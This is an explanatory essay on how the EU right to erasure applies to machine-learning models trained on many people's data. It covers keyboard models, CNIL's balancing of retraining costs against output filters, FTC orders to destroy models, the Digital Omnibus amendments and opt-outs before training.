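# The right to be forgotten and the performance of machine-learning models trained on many people's data

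## What a shared model learns from people's data, and what the law lets them withdraw

The right to be forgotten is a person's legal right to have an organisation delete personal data about them. It is best known from European law, which officially calls it the right to erasure. Lawmakers and judges shaped it around records that someone can find and remove, such as a row in a customer database or a link in search results. Many organisations now also use personal data to train machine-learning models, which are not collections of records. A company can therefore delete everything it has stored about a customer and keep using a model trained on that customer's data.

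A shared model, such as a keyboard predictor, recommender or chatbot, learns from many people's data and then serves all of them. Its accuracy comes from the pooled data, so it tends to work better for everyone as more people contribute. A right to withdraw data therefore seems to conflict with what makes the model useful.

### How a keyboard learns from its users

The language model in a phone keyboard is the easiest of these models to examine. When someone types "see you", the keyboard suggests "tomorrow", "soon" or "later". The language model is a function that takes the words typed so far and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability. These probabilities depend on a few million numbers, called the model's parameters. Training is the search for good values for those numbers.

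It goes like this. A program takes a batch of sentences that people have typed and has the model predict each next word. It then works out, for every parameter, which small change would have made the words people really typed more probable. It averages those changes over the batch, shifts all the parameters slightly, and moves on to the next batch. In symbols:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (average over the batch of ∇ℓ(θₜ; x))

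Here θₜ stands for all the model's parameters after t steps, and ℓ(θₜ; x) measures how badly the model with those parameters predicts sentence x. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way, and η sets the size of the step. Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) made 28,000 updates for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, each on a batch of about 64,000 sentences (*Privacy-Preserving Transformers*).

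No parameter in such a model belongs to one person. Google's engineers gave the figures for an early next-word model in its Gboard keyboard in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019): about 1.4 million parameters, trained in five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model had fewer parameters than contributors. The average contributor supplied 400 sentences, and the effect of those sentences is smeared across the whole list of numbers, mixed with everybody else's. (Google never collected the sentences. The phones computed the adjustments and sent only those to be averaged, a method called federated learning.)

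Suppose one of those 1.5 million people wants her 400 sentences removed from the model. Even if Google had recorded her share of every update, subtracting the total would not produce the model that would have existed without her. Each step's gradient depends on θₜ, the parameters at that step, which already reflect her sentences from earlier steps. Without her, everyone else's later sentences would have produced slightly different updates. The sure way to get the model without her influence is to run the training again without her sentences.

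According to Abouelenin and colleagues, keyboard models are trained on personal text because people do not type on their phones the way they write web pages or textbooks, and a model trained only on general text works poorly for a keyboard. A separate model for each person, trained only on that person's typing, would have too little to learn from, since 400 sentences contain very little of a language.

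It is harder to tell how much each extra contributor adds. Abouelenin and colleagues trained one version on typing from 1.9 million users and another on typing from 6.8 million. With differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to mask each person's contribution, the larger pool raised the next-word score on recent typing from 16.31 to 17.17, and on a set of longer sentences from 27.44 to 28.46. Without the noise, the first score rose only from 17.05 to 17.27 and the second fell from 28.70 to 28.64. The larger run also started from about four times as much web text, so the gains cannot be attributed entirely to the extra users. On this evidence, adding users helps most when the model is trained with differential privacy.

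Data-protection law can also make a shared model worse by limiting how recent its training data is. Because of privacy rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, Microsoft for some time trained SwiftKey's models only on typing from 2018 or earlier. Abouelenin and colleagues report "poor modeling of recent data" as the result. The data predated the word "Covid", for example. This was a general limit on which data the company used, not the result of deletion requests. Microsoft addressed the problem by training on newer typing with differential privacy.

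Developers of medical models also seek more data, and the records they use are far more sensitive. The Comet models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) were trained on 115 billion events, including diagnoses, medication orders and lab results, to predict what will happen to a patient next.

### From a newspaper notice to Article 17

The modern right to be forgotten dates from a Spanish dispute over two newspaper pages. In January and March 1998, the daily *La Vanguardia* printed notices, naming Mario Costeja González, of a property auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still brought them up. He complained to the Spanish data-protection agency, asking that the newspaper alter the pages and that Google remove the links. The agency rejected the first request, because a ministry had ordered the notices published to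 attract bidders, but granted the second, which Google challenged in court.

In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine must, on request, remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. This applies even if the information is true and the page itself stays up lawfully, and the person need not show that the links cause harm. Processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful just because time has passed, as it had here after sixteen years. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by that name. The main exception the judges had in mind was for people with a role in public life.

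The remedy, which lawyers call delisting, deleted very little. The newspaper's archive stayed as it was, and the ruling changed only the results of searches for his name.

The EU then wrote a broader right into Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which is the GDPR's formal title. The law has applied since May 2018. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It must erase a person's data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

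- it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal ground for the processing exists;
- the person objects to the processing, and no overriding legitimate grounds exist (an objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing);
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires the erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child.

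The right does not apply to the extent that the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also does not apply to archiving, research and statistics if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The exceptions do not include keeping a commercial product accurate. Cost appears in Article 17 only as a limit on how far a controller that has published the data must go in telling other controllers about the request.

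The ground a keyboard user can rely on depends mostly on the legal basis the company chose for its training. If the company asked for consent, Article 7(3) lets the user withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it and without giving a reason. The Catalan data-protection authority (APDCAT) explains in *dret a revocar el consentiment* ("right to withdraw consent") that earlier processing stays valid, though the person can then also ask for deletion. So a training run that finished in March remains lawful if she withdraws in April, which leaves open what should happen to the resulting model.

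Many companies do not ask for consent and rely instead on legitimate interest, a legal basis that allows processing as long as the person's interests do not outweigh the organisation's. A user can object to this processing under Article 21 of the GDPR, on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds for continuing. Her objection can therefore fail, whereas a company cannot refuse a withdrawal of consent and must stop the processing that relied on it.

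The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?* explains that a controller has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must announce any extension or refusal, with reasons, within the first month. Five days of training, as for the 2019 Gboard model, would fit within that month, but training a large chatbot might not. The French regulator CNIL accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that the scale of a retraining run can justify the extension, and that a company may retrain periodically to handle many requests together.

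Part of this may change. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would state in the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. A company that found sensitive data, such as health data, in its training material would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since that right would apply anyway. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

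The United States has no federal equivalent. California comes closest to the European model. Its Consumer Privacy Act grants a right to deletion (section 1798.105) and sets a deadline of 45 days, which can be extended to 90. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* notes that the Act's definition of personal information, unusually, covers "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output such information. The law therefore covers some models, but the article says it is unclear what a company must do to their parameters.

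### Three places a request can land

A user who asks the company behind her keyboard app to forget her may want it to delete her sentences from its stored dataset, remove their influence from the trained model, or stop showing certain suggestions to other people. She may well not know which she wants, and the CNIL recommends that companies tell people how they have interpreted a request.

The CNIL considers deleting a person's records from a training dataset comparable to deleting them from any other large dataset. It involves finding the records, removing them, and notifying anyone who received a copy. The records can be hard to find. SwiftKey's engineers, for example, replace names and other entities in the typing data with a placeholder, and the GDPR does not oblige a company to keep identities on file just to answer later requests. The person can help by supplying a username or a sample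 of the data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current system, in which phones upload encrypted typing data that only programs published in advance can process. After a set time the keys stop working, so the data become unreadable without anyone requesting deletion. Phone owners can also opt out. Neither opting out nor the expiry of the keys changes a model that has already finished training.

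The CNIL sees "particular and unprecedented difficulties" with the model itself. A company would first have to establish what the model holds about the person, which it cannot learn from the dataset. *Models in the dark*, a survey of the legal and technical literature by Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), stresses that a model may have kept nothing specific from a given record, and may also produce claims about a person that appeared in no record. Whether a model that does hold traces of a record legally counts as personal data is disputed. The arithmetic of training also makes removal difficult. As Kolpakov writes in *The AI right to unlearn*, an AI cannot simply "delete row 42" as one could in a spreadsheet. But some older kinds of model, such as support vector machines, keep certain training examples intact among their parameters, and some chatbots look facts up in an attached database.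 In those cases a company can find the entry and delete it.

The easiest way to act quickly is to filter the model's outputs, which blocks certain answers but leaves the model unchanged. A filter could stop the keyboard from ever suggesting a particular phone number. The CNIL accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate, provided the company shows that people cannot get around them. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure, because the data stay in the model and users have bypassed such blocks before.

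A filter closely resembles the remedy in *Google Spain*, which removed search links to a newspaper's archive but left the archive in place. The newspaper, however, had its own lawful reason to keep the archive. The keyboard company owns both the filter and the model, so it cannot rely on someone else's right to keep the record.

### The question and four answers to it

There are four main views on how people could keep a real right to withdraw their data from a shared model without making it worse for everyone else. Some legal scholars think a company must always delete the data on request, even if it has to retrain from scratch by training a new model on the dataset without the deleted records. Regulators such as the CNIL would weigh the request against the burden on the company, and accept a filter or a delay when retraining is out of proportion to the harm. A third group wants people to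 choose before training begins, so that there is less to undo afterwards. Some computer scientists want to build models that make deletion easier, for example by training separate parts on separate slices of the data so that one deletion means retraining only one part. Their aim is exact unlearning, a result provably the same as retraining from scratch.

The choice between them depends partly on values and partly on facts that researchers can measure: what a model retains about any one person, how much accuracy it loses when people withdraw their data, whom that loss affects, and whether anyone can remove a person's influence from a trained model.

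## Whether deletion is owed even when it means retraining the model

If the keyboard user with 400 sentences in the model withdraws her consent, the company can delete the sentences from its dataset, but lawyers dispute whether the model still holds personal data about her. If it does, some lawyers think the company must retrain from scratch, whatever that costs. The French regulator CNIL thinks the cost can sometimes excuse the company from retraining.

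### The case for putting the right first

The wording of Article 17 favours the stricter reading. Expense is not among the exceptions to the duty to erase, and the duty itself does not mention cost. This is hard to read as an oversight, because the drafters did allow for cost in the duty to tell other controllers about a request. Article 25, on designing systems to protect data, also tells companies to take "the cost of implementation" into account.

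Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023), in *Algorithms that forget*, reach the same conclusion on technical grounds. Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data can end with different parameters, and nobody can tell from the finished parameters whether a particular person's record shaped them. A company that adjusts its model to remove her influence may well succeed, but it will struggle to prove it. Retraining from scratch without her data avoids the problem. They conclude that Article 17 can therefore support a demand for full retraining, which they consider the only method with a proven guarantee. The GDPR's accountability rule, Article 5(2), strengthens the argument because it makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance. The argument is weakest in treating retraining as the only such method, since engineers can design some models so that a procedure that needs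 less computation gives the same guarantee, though few companies have done so for the models people use every day.

Another argument for deletion rests on the legal rank of the right. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and in *Google Spain* the court held that a person's rights outweigh a search company's economic interest as a rule. A search engine is at least as useful to the public as a phone keyboard, so it is not obvious why the economic interest of a model's owner should carry more weight. noyb, the group run by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, makes this point against the pending changes to the GDPR, which in its view would let AI companies' profits override the right to privacy. It stresses that the changes would also affect people who were never customers of any AI company, and things they typed into chats or social media decades ago. These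 people made no agreement with the company, so it cannot defend using their data by saying they got a good product in return.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, takes a similar position in a paper that the law firm Lawgent commissioned. According to the firm's summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he argues that narrowing the legal definition of personal data would fundamentally undermine data protection and breach the Charter, and that other proposals under discussion would weaken people's rights to object and to an effective remedy. Most of his conclusions concern automated decisions about people, so they apply only indirectly to deleting data from models.

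These arguments are persuasive against the idea that profit automatically wins, but less persuasive as grounds for requiring retraining in every case. A right can outrank commercial interests in general even if not every minor deletion request justifies the cost of retraining.

### When a regulator has ordered models destroyed

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, has made companies destroy models. The best-known case is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the Commission's 2021 complaint, the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology for business customers, and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face embeddings (numerical summaries of a face) it had made without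 express consent, and every model and algorithm it had developed with users' photos.

The Commission had already ordered Cambridge Analytica, in 2019, to destroy algorithms derived from the Facebook data it had harvested. It imposed the same remedy in 2022 on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected children's data without their parents' permission, and in 2023 on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

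These orders show that a regulator can treat a model as part of the ill-gotten data, and that companies survive having to delete it. They are weaker evidence for the keyboard user's claim. The Commission was punishing companies accused of deceiving people or breaking the law, and one order covered everyone's data. It never had to decide whether one person's change of mind justified scrapping a model that a company had built honestly. The nearest European equivalent is the Article 17 ground for erasing unlawfully processed data. The users who had deactivated their Ever accounts come closest to her position, since they had in effect asked the company to forget them, but even they won because the company had broken a promise.

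### CNIL's balance

The opposing view also starts from fundamental rights. The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business as well as personal data, and the GDPR's preamble says that data protection is not absolute and that authorities must balance it proportionately against other rights. On this view, a regulator that considers the cost of retraining is weighing one protected interest against another.

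CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data, and the harm that would follow if the model disclosed them or got them wrong, against the burden on the company's freedom to do business. A model might, for example, attribute a crime to someone or describe a living person as dead. The burden depends on how feasible the remedy is, how much computing, money and staff it would require, and how much environmental damage it would cause.

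Two worked examples show how CNIL applies the test. In the first, a large language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what offices certain public figures hold, and one of them asks the company to erase him from the model. Retraining would be extremely expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In the second, a developer has trained a model for insurers on real claims. It did not anonymize the model, because doing so would have hurt performance. A claimant discovers that the model reveals how the insurer settled her claim when asked certain questions. The developer must in principle offer a way to deal with her request.

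In each of CNIL's examples, all the considerations favor the same outcome. The public figure has little to lose from an accurate statement of his job, and Article 17's exception for freedom of information might defeat his request even if retraining were free. The claimant's finances are private, and a model for insurers is presumably much cheaper to retrain than a general chatbot. CNIL gives no example of the hard case, a private person whose medical history has ended up in a very expensive model. Its general advice would probably lead to an output filter. CNIL also doesn't weigh the interests of the other people the model serves. If retraining without the claimant's data made the model slightly worse for every other insurer, that loss would count only as far as the company could present it as its own.

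CNIL warns companies that if unlearning methods improve, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse. A company that saves up requests for periodic retraining can use filters in the meantime if the next run falls after the legal deadline. After retraining, it must give its customers the new version, if necessary by contract, and CNIL encourages it to have them delete the old one. A company that intends to rely on an exemption must tell people beforehand that their rights are limited.

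CNIL has softened its position. Its July 2024 draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, wanted companies to consider retraining whenever this was not disproportionate to their own rights. That would depend "essentially" on how sensitive the data were and on the risk of disclosure. The final text drops that sentence, weighs cost fully against retraining, and names the filter as the alternative where retraining would be disproportionate. CNIL still calls retraining the most effective technique.

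CNIL's balancing test has a weaker legal basis for some erasure requests than for others. CNIL justifies the test by saying that the right to erasure "essentially results from the right to object", and an objection can fail if the company has compelling legitimate grounds. But objection is only one of the six grounds for erasure in Article 17. When someone withdraws consent, or the company processed the data unlawfully, the article doesn't provide for weighing the company's compelling grounds. The test therefore fits a company that relied on legitimate interest fairly well, but it fits the keyboard user, who gave consent and then withdrew it, much less well. A court that read the article literally might side with her.

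When a developer relies on legitimate interest, a person can at least argue that her case is special. CNIL's 2024 draft gave as examples compromising photographs in a dataset and things someone wrote online as a minor. Such reasons would easily outweigh a modest burden on the developer.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are now deciding how much AI training will rest on legitimate interest, which affects how often the outcome will depend on a balance of this kind. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, has changed direction on this twice in a year.

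The European Commission's opening proposal, of 19 November 2025, would have added an Article 88c confirming that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a change to Article 9 would also have created an exception for sensitive data, such as health or religion, that end up in a training set. In exchange, the Commission offered people an unconditional right to object. Unlike with the ordinary right in Article 21, people would not have had to give reasons and the company could not have refused, so the new right would have given them nearly as much power as withdrawing consent.

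The EU's data-protection authorities responded on 10 February 2026 with the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EDPB is the board of national regulators, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. According to passages in PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, the two bodies wrote that the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models had already confirmed that legitimate interest was available, so "it does not appear necessary" to legislate through Article 88c. If lawmakers kept the article anyway, the two bodies wanted it to refer to the existing three-step test, under which a company must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's rights do not outweigh it. These passages support noyb's account in *Digital Omnibus* that the two bodies did not strictly oppose the article but found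 that it clarified nothing. Agence Europe (2026), by contrast, reported that they favoured it if lawmakers added safeguards. The two bodies also found it unclear how far the unconditional right to object extended.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, rejected Article 88c in a compromise text dated 15 April. Agence Europe noted that this went further than the data-protection bodies had asked. By June much of the deleted material had moved into the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, which can influence how judges interpret it but are not binding (Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026)). In September, with agreement close, industry groups criticised the article's removal as one of the most consequential departures from the Commission's plan and asked for a clear legal basis for AI training (IVSZ's *Joint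 Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

They got most of what they wanted. Later that month, a leaked draft from Ireland, which had taken over the Council presidency in July, restored the AI clause. Several governments resisted. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR had always avoided rules for particular technologies. Ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it. They agreed a revised text on 21 October, with the clause now numbered Article 88bis (Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

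The new article keeps the Commission's legal basis but replaces the unconditional right to object with a reference to the ordinary one in Article 21. noyb complains that this reference adds nothing, which is true for training that rests on legitimate interest. But if Cornelißen is right that the reference covers every legal basis, it would also give a right to object to others, such as people whose data a company uses under a contract. noyb and Cornelißen also disagree about the core of the article. noyb reads it as a presumption that the company's interest prevails, while Cornelißen thinks the interests must still be weighed, because weighing them is part of the legal basis that the article invokes.

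Even on Cornelißen's milder reading, Article 88bis would affect deletion without changing Article 17. Today, someone who wants her data removed from a model can argue that the company had no legal basis for the training. If she is right, the company processed her data unlawfully and must erase them, with no weighing of her reasons against its own. Article 88bis would make that argument much harder to win. She would usually have to object instead, and the outcome would depend on whether her reasons outweighed the company's, including the cost of retraining.

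A second change could have a similar effect. The governments did not change the definition of personal data, but Cornelißen describes a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. A developer that bought a pseudonymised dataset might then not have to erase those people's data, although whoever held the key to the codes still would.

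The closest the package comes to a rule about deletion from models is its clause on leftover sensitive data, which a company must delete or at least keep out of outputs. The clause covers only data that are in the training material incidentally, and the duty applies even if nobody makes a request. Where deletion is technically impossible, the company must also keep the data away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier version in which the duty to delete could lapse if deletion would take disproportionate effort, "such as re-engineering the AI system or model". The exception did not cover data that companies collect from users' prompts. If retraining counts as re-engineering, that version would not have required companies to retrain a model to delete the sensitive data the exception covered.

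That result fits poorly with CNIL's test, in which sensitivity is the main reason to demand more of the company. The October clause lets companies avoid deleting precisely the data that people most want removed. But it would always require a company to at least block the data, whereas CNIL would allow the company to refuse the public figure's request entirely.

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. noyb wrote that the text passed with German support, and Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, names Germany and Ireland as backers of the industry's campaign. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany voted against, together with Austria and Estonia. This account is more specific and matches Austria's public rejection of the compromise two weeks earlier, partly over trade secrets (APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und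 Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026)). Both versions could be true in substance, because Germany had been pressing to loosen the GDPR further. Ströbele Romero reports that it proposed exempting certain companies, non-profits and individuals, and Cornelißen gives weak protection of trade secrets as its main complaint. Germany's vote was therefore hardly a defence of the right to erasure, though Estonia's may partly have been, given its earlier objection to the AI clause.

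Parliament has not agreed its position, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, told a consumer organisation's event that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through before February 2027, so the clauses could well change again.

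### What "disproportionate" would mean in numbers

Neither CNIL nor the reports of the Council's text give a figure for a disproportionate cost. Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the way one counts. For illustration, suppose that 1.5 million people contributed to a model, as in the 2019 Gboard example, and that one in a hundred asks for deletion each year, making 15,000 requests a year. Suppose also that a training run costs €50,000 for a small model and €50 million for a large one.

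| Cost per request | A run for one person | 15,000 requests, one run a year | 15,000 requests, four runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (€50,000 a run) | €50,000 | about €3 | about €13 |
| Large model (€50 million a run) | €50 million | about €3,300 | about €13,300 |

A company that wants to refuse deletion will cite the first column, but that is the wrong one to use because nobody can retrain for each person. At 15,000 requests a year, about 41 arrive every day, so some 200 would be waiting by the end of a five-day training run. Even someone who thinks the right always comes first has to accept handling requests in batches. CNIL accepts this too, so the two sides disagree over whether a company may ever refuse permanently.

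The last column is based on the law's deadline. A company has at most three months to answer a request, including extensions, so it would need to retrain at least four times a year to meet every request by retraining alone. If it retrained once a year, the average person would wait about six months. CNIL suggests using filters between runs, which on its reading makes the cheaper schedule lawful, but the person would then have only a filter for much of the year.

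The GDPR's fines offer one official yardstick for judging a cost of €3,300 or €13,300, though lawmakers designed them for another purpose. A company that violates people's rights under the regulation risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €400 million, twice the cost of four large runs. Lawmakers evidently thought a burden of this size could be proportionate as a punishment, so it is odd to rule out half of it as a cost of compliance. A start-up with the same model and almost no revenue would face a ceiling of €20 million, a tenth of the cost of those runs. Whether the cost is reasonable also depends on the harm. Spending €13,300 seems reasonable to delete a leaked medical history, but not to delete a single "see you tomorrow".

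Many companies would also pay much less than the table suggests, because they train new models anyway. If a company trains a replacement from scratch every year, the only extra cost of removing 15,000 people from the next dataset is the work of finding their records, and only that extra cost should count. A company that develops each new version by continuing to train the old one would not save money this way, since whatever the old model learned from the deleted records would carry over. Neither would a hospital that trains a model once and uses it for years.

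The table also leaves out any loss of accuracy, which could turn out to be the larger cost.

### Costs that come from the developer's own design

A company can plead that retraining is too expensive even when its own choices made it so, for example by training a single model on everyone's data at once or keeping no record of where each item came from. If such costs count in full, the defence gets stronger as a model gets bigger, and a company that has used a hundred million people's data can refuse deletion more easily than one that has used a thousand people's. This is perhaps the best argument against CNIL's test as it stands.

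CNIL's examples support different answers. In the insurance case, the developer avoided anonymity for the sake of performance, and CNIL still expects it to find a solution. In the public figure case, CNIL accepts the burden of retraining as given and does not ask whether the developer could have built the model differently. It urges developers to anonymise either the training data or the model, but attaches no consequence to ignoring that advice when a request comes later.

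Article 25 suggests a better rule. It obliges a company to protect people's rights from the moment it decides how to process their data, while allowing for the state of the art and the cost at that time. The expense of retraining should therefore excuse a company only to the extent that no reasonable design available when it built the model would have avoided that expense. A developer that trained a chatbot in 2020 could probably pass that test, but one that starts a new model in 2027 would have to explain why it did not use a design that makes deletion cheaper. Measurements showing that such a design reduces accuracy would be a good explanation. The company should bear the burden of proof, because only it knows what alternatives it considered.

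CNIL can suggest retraining only where the company still has the training data, and it does not require a company to keep the data for this purpose if the company cannot identify the people in it. A developer can therefore make retraining impossible by destroying its dataset. It would be perverse to penalise a company for this, even though it looks like a loophole, because data protection rules normally call for prompt deletion. Google's system for typing data makes the data unreadable after a set time for that reason. Once the data is gone, someone who asks to have her influence removed from the model can get at most a filter or a promise about the next model.

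## Letting people choose before training begins

Once a company has trained a model, it can rarely grant a deletion request both cheaply and fully. Some regulators and companies therefore favor letting people choose before the first training run. Leaving a person's 400 sentences out of a dataset takes a search and a deletion, and the model then has nothing of theirs to remove. This saves the cost of an extra training run, about €3,300 per request in the earlier example of a large model.

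*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* states that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. The EDPB, the joint board of the EU's national data-protection regulators, adopted this draft on 7 July 2026. Scraping means collecting web pages automatically and in bulk. The draft also gives companies a reason to ask people early. If people's rights would outweigh a company's legitimate interest, the company may still be able to go ahead by adding safeguards beyond those the law requires, such as a "discretionary and prior right to object".

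### Ways to stay out of a training set

The most familiar mechanism is an objection form. Meta has one for Facebook and one for Instagram. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner, a regional German regulator, tells users that they do not have to give reasons and that the objection always takes effect. This arrangement goes further than Article 21 of the GDPR requires, and works much like the unconditional right to object that the EU's governments have dropped from the Digital Omnibus.

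An objection form is easy to honour when the data are tied to an account, and harder to honour for people without one. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner notes in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that Meta has also trained on public web pages and on data it licensed from other companies. People without an account can object to that, but on a different form that asks for more detail and supporting documents.

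Account settings let people opt out with less effort than a form. LinkedIn offers its members both, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). Facebook and Instagram users can also keep their posts out of the training data by making them all private, but fewer people can then see them.

A website can refuse scraping on behalf of everyone who writes on it, usually through robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that automated programs should not fetch. Programs can ignore the file. The EDPB wants AI developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt or through a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop machines. It also treats such a refusal as evidence that users cannot reasonably expect developers to train AI on their data, especially if the platform prohibits that training as well as blocking scrapers. Users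 can reasonably expect it if the platform allows scraping and warns them about it. The absence of a robots.txt file does not mean that anyone has consented. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that ignoring the file now has direct consequences under the GDPR, in addition to the risks under copyright law and the site's terms.

Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt file. In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Zyte questions how far such a file can express a person's wishes. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in the answer, but its doubt is reasonable. A user who wants her forum posts left out cannot make the operator block scrapers, and one who is happy to contribute cannot unblock them. Blocking also removes the whole site, so it can deprive a model of far more text than one person's objection would.

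CNIL and the EDPB both suggest a more personal tool, a list of people who have objected. In the EDPB's version, a person supplies details that identify her on particular sites, and the developer leaves out whatever matches, if possible before collecting anything. The developer then has to store details about people who want it to hold nothing about them, though CNIL at least forbids companies to use these details for anything except handling the request. Matching is also crude, because a common name would exclude data about thousands of strangers, while a username finds only what the person posted herself.

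Filtering needs no action from the person, so, like a website's refusal, it can protect people who don't know they are in the data. A program can search the collected text for strings with a known format, such as telephone or social security numbers, and delete them. Developers can also leave out whole categories, such as location data or sites used mainly by minors. LinkedIn agreed to filter out potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade-union content. Filtering works badly on private information that has no known format. For example, a post saying that the woman next door stopped work after her diagnosis contains no number or name to search for.

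### What regulators now ask for

Reed Smith does not expect the EDPB to finalise its draft before the end of 2026, and EPIC, an American privacy group, has asked the board to go further. The draft covers only private organisations that scrape data from outside sources. It does not cover a keyboard company training on its own users' typing or Meta training on Facebook posts, although the GDPR still applies to both.

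Within that scope, the draft treats consent as unworkable, since a scraper has no relationship with the people whose pages it copies. Under the draft, a developer that collects the recent discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with names and email addresses, should write to each of them, while one that gathers twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its website instead. The EDPB calls it good practice to publish a searchable list of the scraped sites and the dates of collection. People are therefore less likely to hear about a larger, older dataset in time to object.

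The Irish regulator has more influence over the largest companies, many of which have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its September 2026 report covers its dealings with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of those engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission (2026)). Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved problems with transparency. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from evading a detection system. The regulator has told companies that being open afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. People need that notice to use their right to object before training.

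The regulator has gone beyond opt-outs for one kind of data, the messages read by AI agents. These are programs that act for a user and may read her email or direct messages to do so. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published by the Data Protection Commission on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on what their agents extracted from such messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers this training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, partly because the people corresponding with the user probably do not know that an agent is reading their messages. A setting in the user's account could not have given them a choice. The statement does not name the companies, and the commitments will last only as long as the regulator can check them.

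### The dispute over Meta's public posts

Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts is the fullest test so far of letting people choose before training. According to *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in March 2024 that it wanted to train its language model on public content from adults across the EU. ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* reported that by June Meta had sent European users 2 billion notifications and emails with a link to an opt-out form. The DPC statement says that the regulator raised concerns, Meta paused its plan, and the EDPB issued an opinion in December 2024 with general criteria for such cases.

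Meta revived its plan in April 2025, with training to start on 27 May. By then it had simplified the objection form, notified all users a second time, lengthened the notice period, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's outputs. Kobie reports in *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data* that Meta promised to honour objections from the year before as well as new ones, and to leave out private messages with friends and family. The Irish regulator let the training go ahead and asked for a report by that October on how well the safeguards worked.

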